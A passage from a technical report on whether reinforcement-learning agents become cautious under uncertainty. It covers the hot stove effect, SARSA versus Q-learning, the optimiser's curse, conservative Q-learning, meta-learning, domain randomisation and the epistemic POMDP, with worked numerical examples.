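This preference doesn't reduce the average reward when both actions have the same average. If the averages differ, continued exploration eventually leads the algorithm to the better action, but this can take a long time. In one simulation, Haupt and Narayanan compared a sure 0 with a gamble that paid anything from −1 to 1.2 and averaged 0.1. The algorithm was biased towards the sure 0 for a long period. They are concerned that a bank's lending algorithm might refuse applicants with variable credit histories even though those applicants are more likely to repay.

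They also ran simulations that relaxed the theorem's conditions, with 100 runs of each, and the bias persisted. The algorithm still favoured the sure payment when the gamble's payoffs were skewed and when the averages weren't zero. When no action had a guaranteed payoff, it still favoured the actions with the narrowest spread of payoffs but no longer chose them exclusively.

The algorithm takes the sure 0 because it wrongly estimates that lever B loses money. It never measures the spread of payoffs or its own uncertainty. The same error can drive an agent away from a fallback such as asking for help. Suppose that asking is worth 1 when the supervisor answers promptly and −0.5 otherwise, with equal odds, while guessing reliably earns 0.2. Asking is better because it is worth 0.25 on average, but an agent whose first request goes badly may keep guessing for a long time.

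Haupt and Narayanan give two ways to remove the bias. One is to divide each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action. With ε = 0.1, a result from B gets a weight of about 4.5 when B looked bad and about 1 when it looked good. The larger weight makes up for how rarely the agent chooses B when it looks bad. They prove that this restores risk neutrality between an action that always gives 0 and a risky one that averages 0, if exploration fades more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. In their simulations, the method failed when exploration faded faster, and also when they added a third action. Dividing by the probability itself would give unbiased estimates of the rewards, but in simulation it made the algorithm favour risk.

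The other correction adds a bonus to the average reward of each action:

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

*t* is the number of rounds so far, *N* is how often the agent has tried the action, and ρ (rho) sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 1, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 0.83 and one tried 500 times gets 0.12. The bonus makes a neglected action more and more attractive until the agent tries it again. The bonus works for any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. In the simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough, but 0.02 was too small.

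Both corrections are improvements by the standard of expected reward, and both take the agent's apparent prudence away.

### Walking beside a cliff

Learning can also make an agent careful for a sounder reason. An agent sometimes explores by taking a random action, which is dangerous in some places.

A textbook example puts an agent on a grid with the start and the goal at two corners and a cliff along the edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs right beside the cliff, and a safer one loops away from it. The agent picks a direction at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), so with four directions it steps towards the cliff by accident 2.5% of the time.

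Two standard algorithms learn different routes here. Both keep a table of action values, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, both move the relevant entry towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. They differ in how they estimate what comes next:

$$\text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s',a)$$

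In SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state *s*′, even if that action was chosen at random. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest estimated value in *s*′, even if the agent then takes a different one.

SARSA's values for the squares beside the cliff therefore include the expected loss from accidental falls. If ten squares of the short route border the cliff and the safer route takes four extra steps, ten 2.5% chances of losing 100 add up to an average loss of about 25, so SARSA learns to take the detour. Q-learning values each square as if the agent will never slip again, so it learns to walk along the edge. That route is best for an agent that doesn't explore, but while the agent is still exploring, it occasionally falls, and its average reward is lower than SARSA's.

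The agent trained with SARSA passes the test for caution because it shifts to the safer route as its next move becomes less predictable. The calculation is the same as in the icy bend example, except that the randomness comes from the agent's own moves.

The caution therefore depends on how often the agent slips. With the numbers above, the average loss beside the cliff is about 250ε, which is less than the loss from the detour when ε is below about 1.6%. If exploration gradually fades while learning continues, SARSA also moves to the edge, and the two algorithms end up with the same policy. If the designers stop the learning before they switch exploration off, the agent keeps taking a detour it no longer needs. Both algorithms would have counted slips caused by the environment, such as gusts of wind pushing the agent towards the cliff during training, because the wind affects which state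 comes next.

### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Q-learning's update takes the maximum of several estimates, and this introduces an error that works against caution.

Suppose an agent has ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and it estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is usually one with a large upward error. On average, the estimate for the chosen action is 1.54.

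If the agent also has a safe action that it knows is worth 1, it should take that action every time. But it will reject the safe action whenever at least one of the ten estimates is above 1. Each estimate has an 84.1% chance of being below 1, so the probability that all ten are below 1 is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. The agent therefore rejects the safe action about 82% of the time, and earns 0 instead of 1 when it does.

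The problem grows with the number of actions the agent compares:

| Uncertain actions, all truly worth 0 | How good the best one looks, on average | How often the agent passes over a safe 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | Almost always |

The agent also passes over the safe action more often as uncertainty grows, which is the opposite of caution. With ten actions, it does so 21% of the time when errors are half as large and 98% of the time when they are twice as large.

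Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimiser's curse in a paper about people who choose between projects based on estimates and are then disappointed. The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, because errors have less influence on which one wins. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the numbers in *The Optimizer's Curse* after finding an error in their simulation, but this pattern remained.

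The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief. If the agent's prior is that each action's value is around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it should multiply every estimate by 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. An action estimated at 1.54 then counts as 0.31, so the agent chooses the safe action, which is worth 1. Larger errors would shrink the estimates further, so the agent would become more cautious as its uncertainty grew. But this requires a reasonable prior, which the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms don't have.

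In Q-learning the error also accumulates. The inflated maximum at one state becomes part of the estimated value of the action that led there, which is then used in the maximum at the previous state, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.95, a constant upward error of 1 in every maximum adds 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 to the estimated values.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that Q-learning can greatly overvalue bets in roulette. The player chose among 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walked away with nothing. Walking away, the fallback, was the best action. After 100,000 trials, each of which updated the value of every action once, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that declined more slowly, the estimates were between $9.58 and $9.64, still more than $9.60 too high. In theory, Q-learning reaches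 the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, but here its estimates were still far off after 17 million updates of single bets.

Van Hasselt's solution was to keep two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience. The first is used to pick the action that looks best, and the second to estimate that action's value. An upward error in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so in the example above, the chosen action looks worth 0 on average. An agent that compared this second estimate with the safe 1 would pass over the safe action 16% of the time instead of 82%. Van Hasselt proved that this estimate is never too high on average, though it can be too low when the actions differ in true value. In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much more quickly.

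*Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement-learning algorithms, and says it can persist throughout training when an algorithm builds its estimates on other imperfect estimates.

### When the agent can test its estimates and when it can't

The hot stove effect makes a learner undervalue uncertain options, while taking the maximum of its value estimates makes it overvalue them. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the agent can act on its estimates and see the results.

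If the agent choosing among the ten worthless actions keeps learning as it acts, it first takes the one that looks worth 1.54, earns about 0, and lowers its estimate. It then tries the next most promising action, and settles on the safe one once all ten estimates are below 1. Each test earns 1 less on average than the safe action would have, but the testing corrects the overestimates. An underestimate can persist because, if one of the ten were worth 2 but looked worth 0.5, the agent would find out only by exploring. Denrell makes the general point that such learners correct their overestimates and keep their underestimates. Over time, this pushes them towards caution.

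In another textbook example, an agent can either finish at once with a reward of 0 or move to a state with many actions whose rewards are noisy and average -0.1. Q-learning at first chooses the losing state much more often than it should, then mostly corrects itself. This works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If the action that looks worth 1.54 is driving off a real cliff, the agent corrects its estimate too late.

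In many applications, the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset and can't try an action to see what happens. This is called offline reinforcement learning. A hospital may want to learn a treatment policy from past records, for example, or a car company a driving policy from recorded trips. The algorithm looks for the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions with large overestimates, and no new experience corrects them. The errors are likely to be largest for actions that the dataset hardly covers. If no recorded driver took a bend at 120 km/h, the network still produces a value for doing so, but there is no data to check it against.

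### Pessimism as a repair

The usual response is pessimism, which means using a low estimate of an action's value when there is little evidence about it. One widely used method is conservative Q-learning (CQL). *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes CQL as raising the values of actions that appear in the dataset and lowering the values of actions drawn from another distribution, such as a uniform one.

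The effect is easiest to calculate for a single decision with a separate value for each action. Let β(*a*) be the share of the dataset in which action *a* appears, μ(*a*) its share in the other distribution, and *q̂*(*a*) the ordinary estimate of its worth. CQL then minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a \mu(a)Q(a)-\sum_a\beta(a)Q(a)\Big)+\frac12\sum_a\beta(a)\big(Q(a)-\hat q(a)\big)^2$$

The first part does the pushing, with a strength of α, and the second keeps the values close to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

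$$Q(a)=\hat q(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

The rarer an action is in the dataset, the more CQL subtracts from its value. Suppose the safe action makes up 90% of the records and each of the ten uncertain actions makes up 1%. With a uniform μ and α = 0.2, CQL subtracts 1.62 from each uncertain action's value and adds 0.18 to the safe one's. The agent now chooses an uncertain action only if its estimated value before the subtraction is at least 2.80. This happens about 2.5% of the time, compared with 82% without CQL's adjustments.

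But the size of the penalty depends only on how rare an action is. Suppose the safe action makes up 1% of the records, one of the worthless actions makes up 90%, and the other nine make up 1% each. The safe action is still certain to earn 1, but CQL values it at −0.62. It values the common worthless action at about 0.18, because 90% of the records give a good estimate of its true worth. The agent therefore prefers the common worthless action and never takes the safe one, even though CQL was designed to be conservative.

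CQL is therefore cautious, in this report's sense, only if the familiar actions are also the safe ones. They often are, because hospitals and drivers generally avoid disasters. A fallback that nobody used is a different case. If the people in the records never asked for help, an agent trained this way will treat asking for help as one of the worst things it can do. (These calculations use a separate value for each action. In a neural network, a change to one value also moves others, so the penalty is less exact.)

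Pessimism can also arise by accident. In a task that continues indefinitely, adding the same constant *b* to every reward raises every true action value by *b*/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the best. Sun and colleagues point out that the shift still greatly affects a neural network whose estimates start near zero. With γ = 0.99 and *b* = 1, all the true values rise by 100. Training raises the estimates for actions in the dataset towards their new values, but the estimates for unseen actions tend to lag behind, so the agent avoids those actions. Subtracting a constant makes untried actions look better than anything the agent has experienced, so the agent seeks them out. Sun and colleagues report that the positive shift improved existing offline algorithms and the negative shift improved exploration.

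A designer might choose between rewarding a robot for each second it stays upright and penalising it for each second it takes, without thinking of this as a decision about caution. (In a task that can end early, the choice also changes which policy is best, because a reward for each second gives the agent a reason to dawdle.)

Pessimism combined with a dataset of safe behaviour can make an agent careful even when the reward is useless. Suppose a company records trips by professional drivers, and a fault sets every reward in the dataset to 0. An algorithm that only maximises reward would rate all actions equally. A pessimistic algorithm might value the drivers' actions at 0 and everything else at −20, so its best policy is to copy the drivers in situations they reached. Because the drivers didn't crash, the policy mostly won't either.

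The agent might stay on the road even if the reward favored leaving it. If the fault instead subtracted 1 for every step of normal driving, then with γ = 0.9, driving normally forever would be worth −10, which is still better than the −20 for leaving the road. With a penalty of only 5 for unfamiliar actions, the agent would leave the road. The careful driving comes from the penalty and from the drivers in the dataset, and the same algorithm would learn to tailgate if those drivers tailgated.

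## Can training in many environments teach an agent to allow for what it does not know?

An agent that trains in one maze learns the way through it, but an agent that faces a new maze each time, across thousands of mazes, has to learn how to search because no single route works in all of them. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this contrast in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* to introduce what is probably the best argument that training on expected reward can produce caution. They argue that if an agent has memory and trains on expected reward across many environments, its policy approaches the Bayes-optimal one, even though nobody gives it a model of its own uncertainty.

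The method, memory-based meta-learning, needs only a small change to ordinary training. At the start of each episode, the training program wipes the agent's memory and picks an environment at random, without telling the agent which one. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and its memory carries information from each step to the next. Between episodes, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights towards higher reward as usual. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, so the agent can store what it learns about a new environment only in its memory.

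### Two levers and a thousand episodes

Suppose an agent gets two pulls per episode, each on either lever A or lever B. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives either 1 or 0. In half of the environments B gives 1 on 80% of pulls, and in the other half it does so on 20%.

If the agent pulls B first in 1,000 training episodes, it wins in 500 of them. Of those wins, 400 come from good levers and 100 from bad ones. If it pulls B again after a win, it wins about 340 times out of 500, or 68%. After a loss, the proportions are reversed, and a second pull of B wins only 32% of the time.

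Nobody tells the agent these percentages, but they determine how much each policy earns. Always pulling A earns 1 per episode on average, and so does always pulling B. Starting with B, then staying with it after a win and switching to A after a loss, earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.09. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the third policy.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same numbers. After one win, the probability that B is good rises from 50% to 80%, so the chance of another win is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agent never has to apply the formula, because the episodes that begin with a win already contain good and bad levers in the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues describe this as Bayes' rule implicitly filtering the training samples. A network without memory couldn't benefit from this, because it receives the same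 input at both pulls.

After a loss, the resulting agent moves to the sure payment, as a cautious agent would. But it takes the unknown lever on the first pull, when it is most unsure. It does so even if A pays slightly more, at 0.55. Trying B first then earns 1.115 on average, compared with 1.10 for pulling A twice, because the result of the first pull helps the agent choose the second.

Now let every losing pull of B cost 1. B is then worth 0 on average at first and only 0.36 after a win, so an agent with two pulls never touches it. If the agent did have evidence about B from earlier pulls, then on its last pull it should choose B over a sure 0.5 only when it is at least 92% sure that B is good. The Bayes-optimal policy is careful when mistakes are expensive and curious when they are cheap, and training on the average is enough to produce both. (It is still risk-neutral, as Grau-Moya and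 colleagues pointed out.)

### How close do trained networks come?

The argument holds only if the network can represent the best policy, training finds that policy, and there are enough sampled episodes to approximate the true average. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best solution. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the theory and also requires an expressive enough network and training that fully converges.

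Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the theory on problems small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Four of their tasks were two-armed bandits, in which the agent chooses between two levers, as in the example above, but doesn't know the odds of either. In one, the program chose each lever's chance of giving a reward uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode, and the agent then had 20 pulls.

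A Bayes-optimal agent needs to track only four numbers in this game: the wins and losses so far on each of the two levers. This makes the problem much easier, because after 20 pulls there are only 1,771 possible sets of counts, compared with about 1.1 trillion possible histories.

The trained networks earned practically the same reward as the exact solution. For the bandits, the researchers compared rewards rather than individual choices, because several policies can be equally good. Separate training runs differed early on but settled into the same behaviour. In the episodes shown, the networks kept playing well for 30 pulls, although their training episodes had only 20.

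Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained agents' memory with the exact solution's running counts. They trained one network to translate the counts into the agent's memory and another to translate the memory into counts. The trained agents and the exact solution did broadly similar calculations. The match was imperfect in one direction, probably because the trained agents stored more than they needed. For instance, an agent may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different histories when only the counts matter.

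This is good evidence that the theory works when its conditions hold. It is weaker evidence about large problems, because Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with known solutions and say that either condition may fail in more complex cases. Ortega and colleagues add that without shortcuts like the four counts, the number of histories an agent has to tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

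### Drones that learn to fly more slowly

Robotics engineers use a related method called domain randomisation. They train a robot's controller in simulation and vary the simulated physics at random, because they don't know the real robot's physics exactly. Venkataraman and Seiler randomly varied the strength of their controller's actions during training, and the controller became less fragile.

*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a policy that became more careful this way. The researchers trained small neural networks to race a drone through seven gates on a figure-eight track. The drone earned reward for progress towards the next gate, lost a little for spinning, and lost 10 for a collision, which also ended the episode. For each network, the researchers varied the simulated drone's properties, such as motor power, by up to 0, 10, 20 or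 30%. The reward was the same for all the networks.

The table gives the results for a drone with 3-inch propellers. The crash rates come from 1,000 simulated flights of the standard drone, and the last column comes from three real flights per network.

| Variation in training | Average simulated speed (m/s) | Simulated crashes | Gates passed in 12 seconds of real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 0.6% | 5–7 |
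| 10% | 8.5 | 0.3% | 38–39 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 0.0% | 35–36 |
| 30% | 6.9 | 0.0% | 37 |

More variation produced slower flight and fewer crashes. The crash rate also fell on a larger drone, from 2.0% to 0.1%. This is probably because a fast line through the gates works for the standard drone but fails for one with weaker motors, so when training averages over both, it is worth giving up some speed. The network trained without variation was the fastest in simulation but failed on the real drone, which never quite matches its simulated version. The network that performed best on the real drone had trained with 10% variation, so wider variation wasn't always better.

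This is a limited kind of caution in response to model uncertainty. The networks receive only the drone's current state and the positions of the gates. They have no record of how the drone responded a second ago, so they can't detect that it is a powerful one and speed up. Each network's level of caution is fixed by how much the drones varied in training, and doesn't change with how much is still unknown in the current flight. Ferede and colleagues tried giving the network its recent actions and states, and even the drone's true properties, but were surprised to see no clear improvement. They suggest that longer training or different settings might change this.

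Another network trained on ranges of drone properties wide enough to include both sizes. It flew both, but more slowly, and it crashed in 5.4% of simulated flights on the smaller drone. The networks trained for one size crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated flights on the other, whose properties were outside their training range.

### A map that works in every training zoo

In the lever game, the agent couldn't tell during training which kind of environment it was in. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that can tell, and that has to find the otters to feed them. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can use a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are, which works if the robot reads the map correctly.

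The robot trains in a limited number of zoos. With enough practice, its network can learn to read all of their maps without error, so following the map succeeds 100% of the time, while peeking succeeds 95% of the time. Training on expected reward therefore favours following the map. In a new zoo, the robot might read the map correctly only 80% of the time, and peeking would then be the better choice.

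Peeking is the fallback here, and the robot drops it because peeking earned less reward in every training zoo. This can happen even if the new zoo comes from exactly the same distribution as the training zoos, so the problem is different from that of the digit reader and the boot.

The lever game turned out better because ignorance was part of the training. The agent began every episode not knowing whether B was good, and it lost reward if it acted as though it knew. The zookeeper, by contrast, could read all the maps during training and became ignorant only after it left the training zoos, so it had no reason to prepare for misreading a map.

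Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let *D* be everything the agent experienced in training. Many possible environments *M* are consistent with *D*. They agree about the training zoos but disagree about what an unfamiliar map means. Given some prior belief, each has a probability *P*(*M* | *D*). The *epistemic POMDP* is a game in which each episode runs as follows:

1. Chance picks an environment *M* with probability *P*(*M* | *D*).
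2. The agent acts in *M* until the episode ends.
3. The agent sees its ordinary observations but never learns directly which *M* chance picked.

POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, meaning one in which the agent can't see the full state. The hidden part here is the identity of *M*, and it is hidden only because the agent's training was limited. To anyone who can read the map, the zoo hides nothing. A policy's score in this game is

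$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid D)\,J_M(\pi)$$

This is the objective of the Bayes-optimal policy described earlier, with each environment weighted by how probable it still is after training. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the prior belief is right, this score equals the policy's expected reward in a new situation. The policy with the highest score is therefore the best one to deploy. Ordinary training instead maximises reward in the training set, as though that were the whole environment.

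### Repeating a wrong guess

A guessing game shows how much this can matter. The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a standard dataset of clothing images with ten labels. If it names the item correctly, it gets 0 and the episode ends. If it is wrong, it loses 1 and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

When an agent can see the full state, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses no memory. Suppose an agent gets several guesses at a picture's label. Each training picture has one correct label, so the best policy for the training set always gives that label. On a new picture, the same policy gives the label the network rates highest. If that label is wrong, the agent repeats it until it runs out of guesses, because the picture hasn't changed and the policy has no memory.

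Suppose the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, the discount factor is 0.9, and there is no limit on guesses. An agent that repeats a wrong guess forever loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This happens for one picture in ten, so its average loss is 1.0 per picture. If the agent instead switches to a correct second guess, it loses only 1 on those pictures, and its average loss is 0.1. Even picking labels at random after the first mistake would reduce the average loss to about 0.53.

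Ghosh and colleagues ran the experiment with a deep Q-network trained on 10,000 pictures and compared the network with two altered agents. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from the most to the least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the unaltered network did worst on new ones.

A lack of experience with wrong guesses doesn't explain this, because the researchers included every possible guess for every picture in the network's training data. A wrong guess about a training picture can only teach the network to keep giving the correct label. It doesn't teach the network to be less confident in its top label for a picture it has never seen. Adding memory might not help much either, since a network that has learned the training pictures thoroughly hardly ever needs a second guess.

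Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, notes that a deterministic policy would be fine if the training set contained every picture the agent could see. With less data, an agent that guesses at random eventually beats it, because the random agent will at some point guess correctly.

The best policy depends on whether the agent can remember its guesses. If it can, it should try the labels from most to least likely. If it can't, it should randomise, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability when there is no discounting. For example, if a picture is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1, an agent without memory should say "shirt" three times as often as "coat". It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 for an agent with memory. If it always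 said "shirt", it would never finish when the picture was a coat, which happens one time in ten.

### When the safe action is never the best one

Failing to allow for uncertainty can do more harm in other settings than in guessing games. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the training environments can do arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal one. It can do worse than choosing at random even if it is the best policy in nearly every environment the agent might be in.

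Their proof uses a choice between two actions, "stay" and "switch". Suppose staying always earns 0, while switching earns 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 199 per step in the rest. "Always switch" is the best policy in 99% of environments, but it loses 1 per step on average, while choosing at random loses 0.5 and staying loses nothing. An agent that couldn't recognise the bad environments would learn to stay if its training included them at their true frequency, but it would learn to switch if its training missed them.

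A second result relevant to caution is that the best action under uncertainty may be suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three actions. The first action earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third earns 0 in both. An agent that knew which environment it was in would never take the third action, but without that knowledge it should, because each of the other two loses 0.5 per step on average.

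This proof applies to agents without memory. An agent with memory could try the first action once, see the reward and choose correctly from then on. That would be worth doing if the episode was long enough and the first mistake did no lasting damage. Memory doesn't help if the agent gets only one step or the first mistake is fatal.

A digit reader that knew the label of a picture would never ask for help, so asking is not the best action in any single environment. Finding the best action in each possible environment and then choosing among those actions therefore can't produce a cautious policy, because the cautious action may not be among them. The agent finds that action only by optimising over the environments together, without knowing which one it is in.

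### Does adding randomness help?

Since a deterministic policy can get stuck, one might simply make the policy more random. A common way to do this is entropy regularisation, or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is, and the algorithm adds a bonus for it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]$$

Here 𝓗 is the entropy of the policy's choice in state *s*, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1, an agent that can earn 2 from one lever and 1 from another pulls the better lever 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. It earns 1.73 on average instead of 2, but it still earns something if the better lever breaks.

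However, those percentages depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so they are the same whether the agent has tried each lever ten times or ten thousand. Rahme argues more generally that an agent's randomness should reflect how confident it is, and that adding it uniformly is suboptimal.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that generic randomness can fail almost completely. Their example is a tree of left and right turns, with a prize at either the far left or the far right. Suppose there are 20 turns. The agent can see where it is in the tree but has no memory of earlier attempts, and it returns to the start after each failure. Its best policy is to toss a coin at the first turn and then keep going in the same direction, which finds the prize in half of all attempts. If an entropy bonus also makes it take the wrong direction 10% of the time at each later turn, it succeeds in only about 7%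 of attempts. A deterministic agent does no better overall, because it never finds the prize in half of the environments. The agent needs to act randomly only at the first turn, where it is unsure which way to go.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that entropy regularisation guarantees a minimum level of reward even when an adversary alters the environment within certain limits. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal before the researchers put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularised policy used many routes and often got round it. In another experiment, the robot had to put a peg in a hole that an adversary could move. Only the entropy-regularised policy succeeded when the hole moved by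 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both failed when it moved further.

The guarantee that the agent will do well on a reward *r* in altered environments holds only if it trains on a different, more pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of *r* plus a term for the randomness of the next state. The logarithm makes the agent averse to risk, as the square root did earlier, so some of the robustness comes from changing the reward. The randomness term can be hard to calculate unless every state is equally noisy. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the entropy bonus has to be relatively large. When they nudged the puck during a trial, only the policy with the largest bonus withstood the bigger nudges.

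The two papers are compatible. Eysenbach and Levine guarantee the agent a minimum reward under a limited set of changes, but that minimum can be far below what the best policy would get. Their policies also vary how randomly they act. In a navigation task, the agent moved predictably near areas with high penalties and more randomly elsewhere. But it was responding to the penalty for a mistake, which it knew from training, and not to any gap in its knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues do describe a special case in which entropy regularisation gives the best memoryless policy for the guessing game. The rewards must happen to encode the agent's beliefs about which label is right, and there is no reason to expect ordinary rewards to do that.

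### Four policies that are penalised for disagreeing

The epistemic POMDP is too complicated to solve exactly for most tasks, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of four policies that train side by side. Each policy gets its own random sample of the training levels. The samples overlap but differ slightly, and together they represent the range of environments the agent might be in. Each policy trains to earn reward in its own sample and is penalized for departing from the group's combined policy.

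The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. If every member goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, so does the group. If one member goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the group goes each way half the time. The group therefore acts more randomly where its members disagree, a property that plain entropy regularisation lacks.

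The researchers tested the method on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They chose Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball because earlier work had found a large gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. The agents trained on 200 levels. On new levels, the ensemble scored clearly higher than PPO, a widely used algorithm, in three of the games. In BigFish it matched PPO, and its results varied less between runs. PPO already had an entropy bonus in these tests, so the bonus alone did not close the gap.

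When PPO was trained on expected reward with only 50 levels of Maze, its score on new levels fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it started from. The ensemble avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty for disagreement beat PPO on Maze but did not match the full method, which suggests that training several policies accounts for only part of the gain.

These results come from four games, with five runs each, on the benchmark's easier setting. Ghosh and colleagues call their approximation crude, because four policies can represent only a few of the possible environments, and they say that better approximations may be hard to scale up. The scores also measure success at the games rather than caution. Acting at random when unsure is a good way out of a maze, where a wrong turn only wastes time, but it would be dangerous beside a cliff. An agent will stop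 or ask for help only if those actions are available and the ensemble has learned that they bring more reward when its members disagree.

### Would many more environments solve the problem?

With enough zoos, the robot would learn to read maps in general. Following the map would then be the right choice, and the robot would have less to be careful about. But a policy that makes fewer mistakes isn't necessarily better at handling the ones it still makes. In the guessing game, suppose that more pictures raise the agent's accuracy from 90% to 99%. The average loss from repeating wrong guesses then falls from 1.0 to 0.1. Switching to a correct second guess would reduce it to 0.01, so an agent that repeats its guess still loses ten times as much as it needs to.

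The number of environments also affects whether the agent can memorise them. If an agent with memory never met the same picture twice, its first guesses would be wrong about as often in training as afterwards. It would then lose reward by repeating wrong guesses and could learn to rule out labels it had already tried, just as the agent with two levers learned to switch. Ortega and colleagues assume this situation, with a fresh draw for every episode. Ghosh and colleagues used at most 200 game levels, which is far from that situation, so their experiments don't settle how many levels an ordinary agent would need.

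Ferede and colleagues ran a more recent and less direct test with drones. Their simulator picks each property of the drone from a continuous range, so there is no fixed list of drones to memorise. Training on this variety produced a network that could fly both sizes of drone, which none of the more narrowly trained networks could do, but it didn't adapt to the particular drone it was flying. On real flights with the smaller drone, it passed 31 gates in 12 seconds, compared with 37 for the network trained on that drone with 30% variation.

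Rare environments remain a problem even for very large training sets. If one environment in 10,000 contains a trap, a designer who samples 10,000 environments at random has a 37% chance of never drawing one. With 100,000 samples, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. But drawing a trapped environment may not make the agent cautious in general, because an agent that can recognise the few trapped environments from training can learn to avoid the traps there and behave as before everywhere else.

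## What does a trained policy do in situations unlike its training?

However many environments a policy is trained in, it will eventually meet something that none of them contained, such as the boot shown to the digit reader or the car's first snowfall. Researchers have found that some policies then become careful, some become erratic, and others carry on as though nothing had changed.

### Why training leaves this open

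One can rewrite the expected reward as a sum over states:

$$J_M(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

Here *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state *s*, with later steps discounted, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward for action *a* in that state. If the policy never reaches a state, the share is zero, and what the policy would do there doesn't affect the total. For example, two digit readers could agree on all 60,000 training pictures but differ on a picture of a boot, with one asking for help and the other calling it a 6. Their expected reward in training would be the same, so the reward does not favor either one.

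A neural network uses the same weights for every picture, so each adjustment that improves its reading of digits also changes its response to the boot. If the policy were instead a table with a separate entry for each picture, the boot's entry would keep its starting value. Nothing in training corrects the network's response to the boot, so that response depends on how the network extrapolates from digits.

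*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a sine curve and a polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so slightly noisy data from that range isn't enough to tell them apart. But at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

The argument that training on averages approximates Bayes' rule also doesn't apply to inputs that training never produces. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the input, which is zero for these inputs. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) makes this point and supports it with an experiment in which 100 small networks, trained from different random seeds, varied in their predictions where there was no training data.

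### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Many researchers expected neural networks to make arbitrary, overconfident errors on strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often drifted towards one fixed value. That value was close to the best constant guess, meaning the single prediction with the lowest average error on the training data for a network that can't see its input:

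$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

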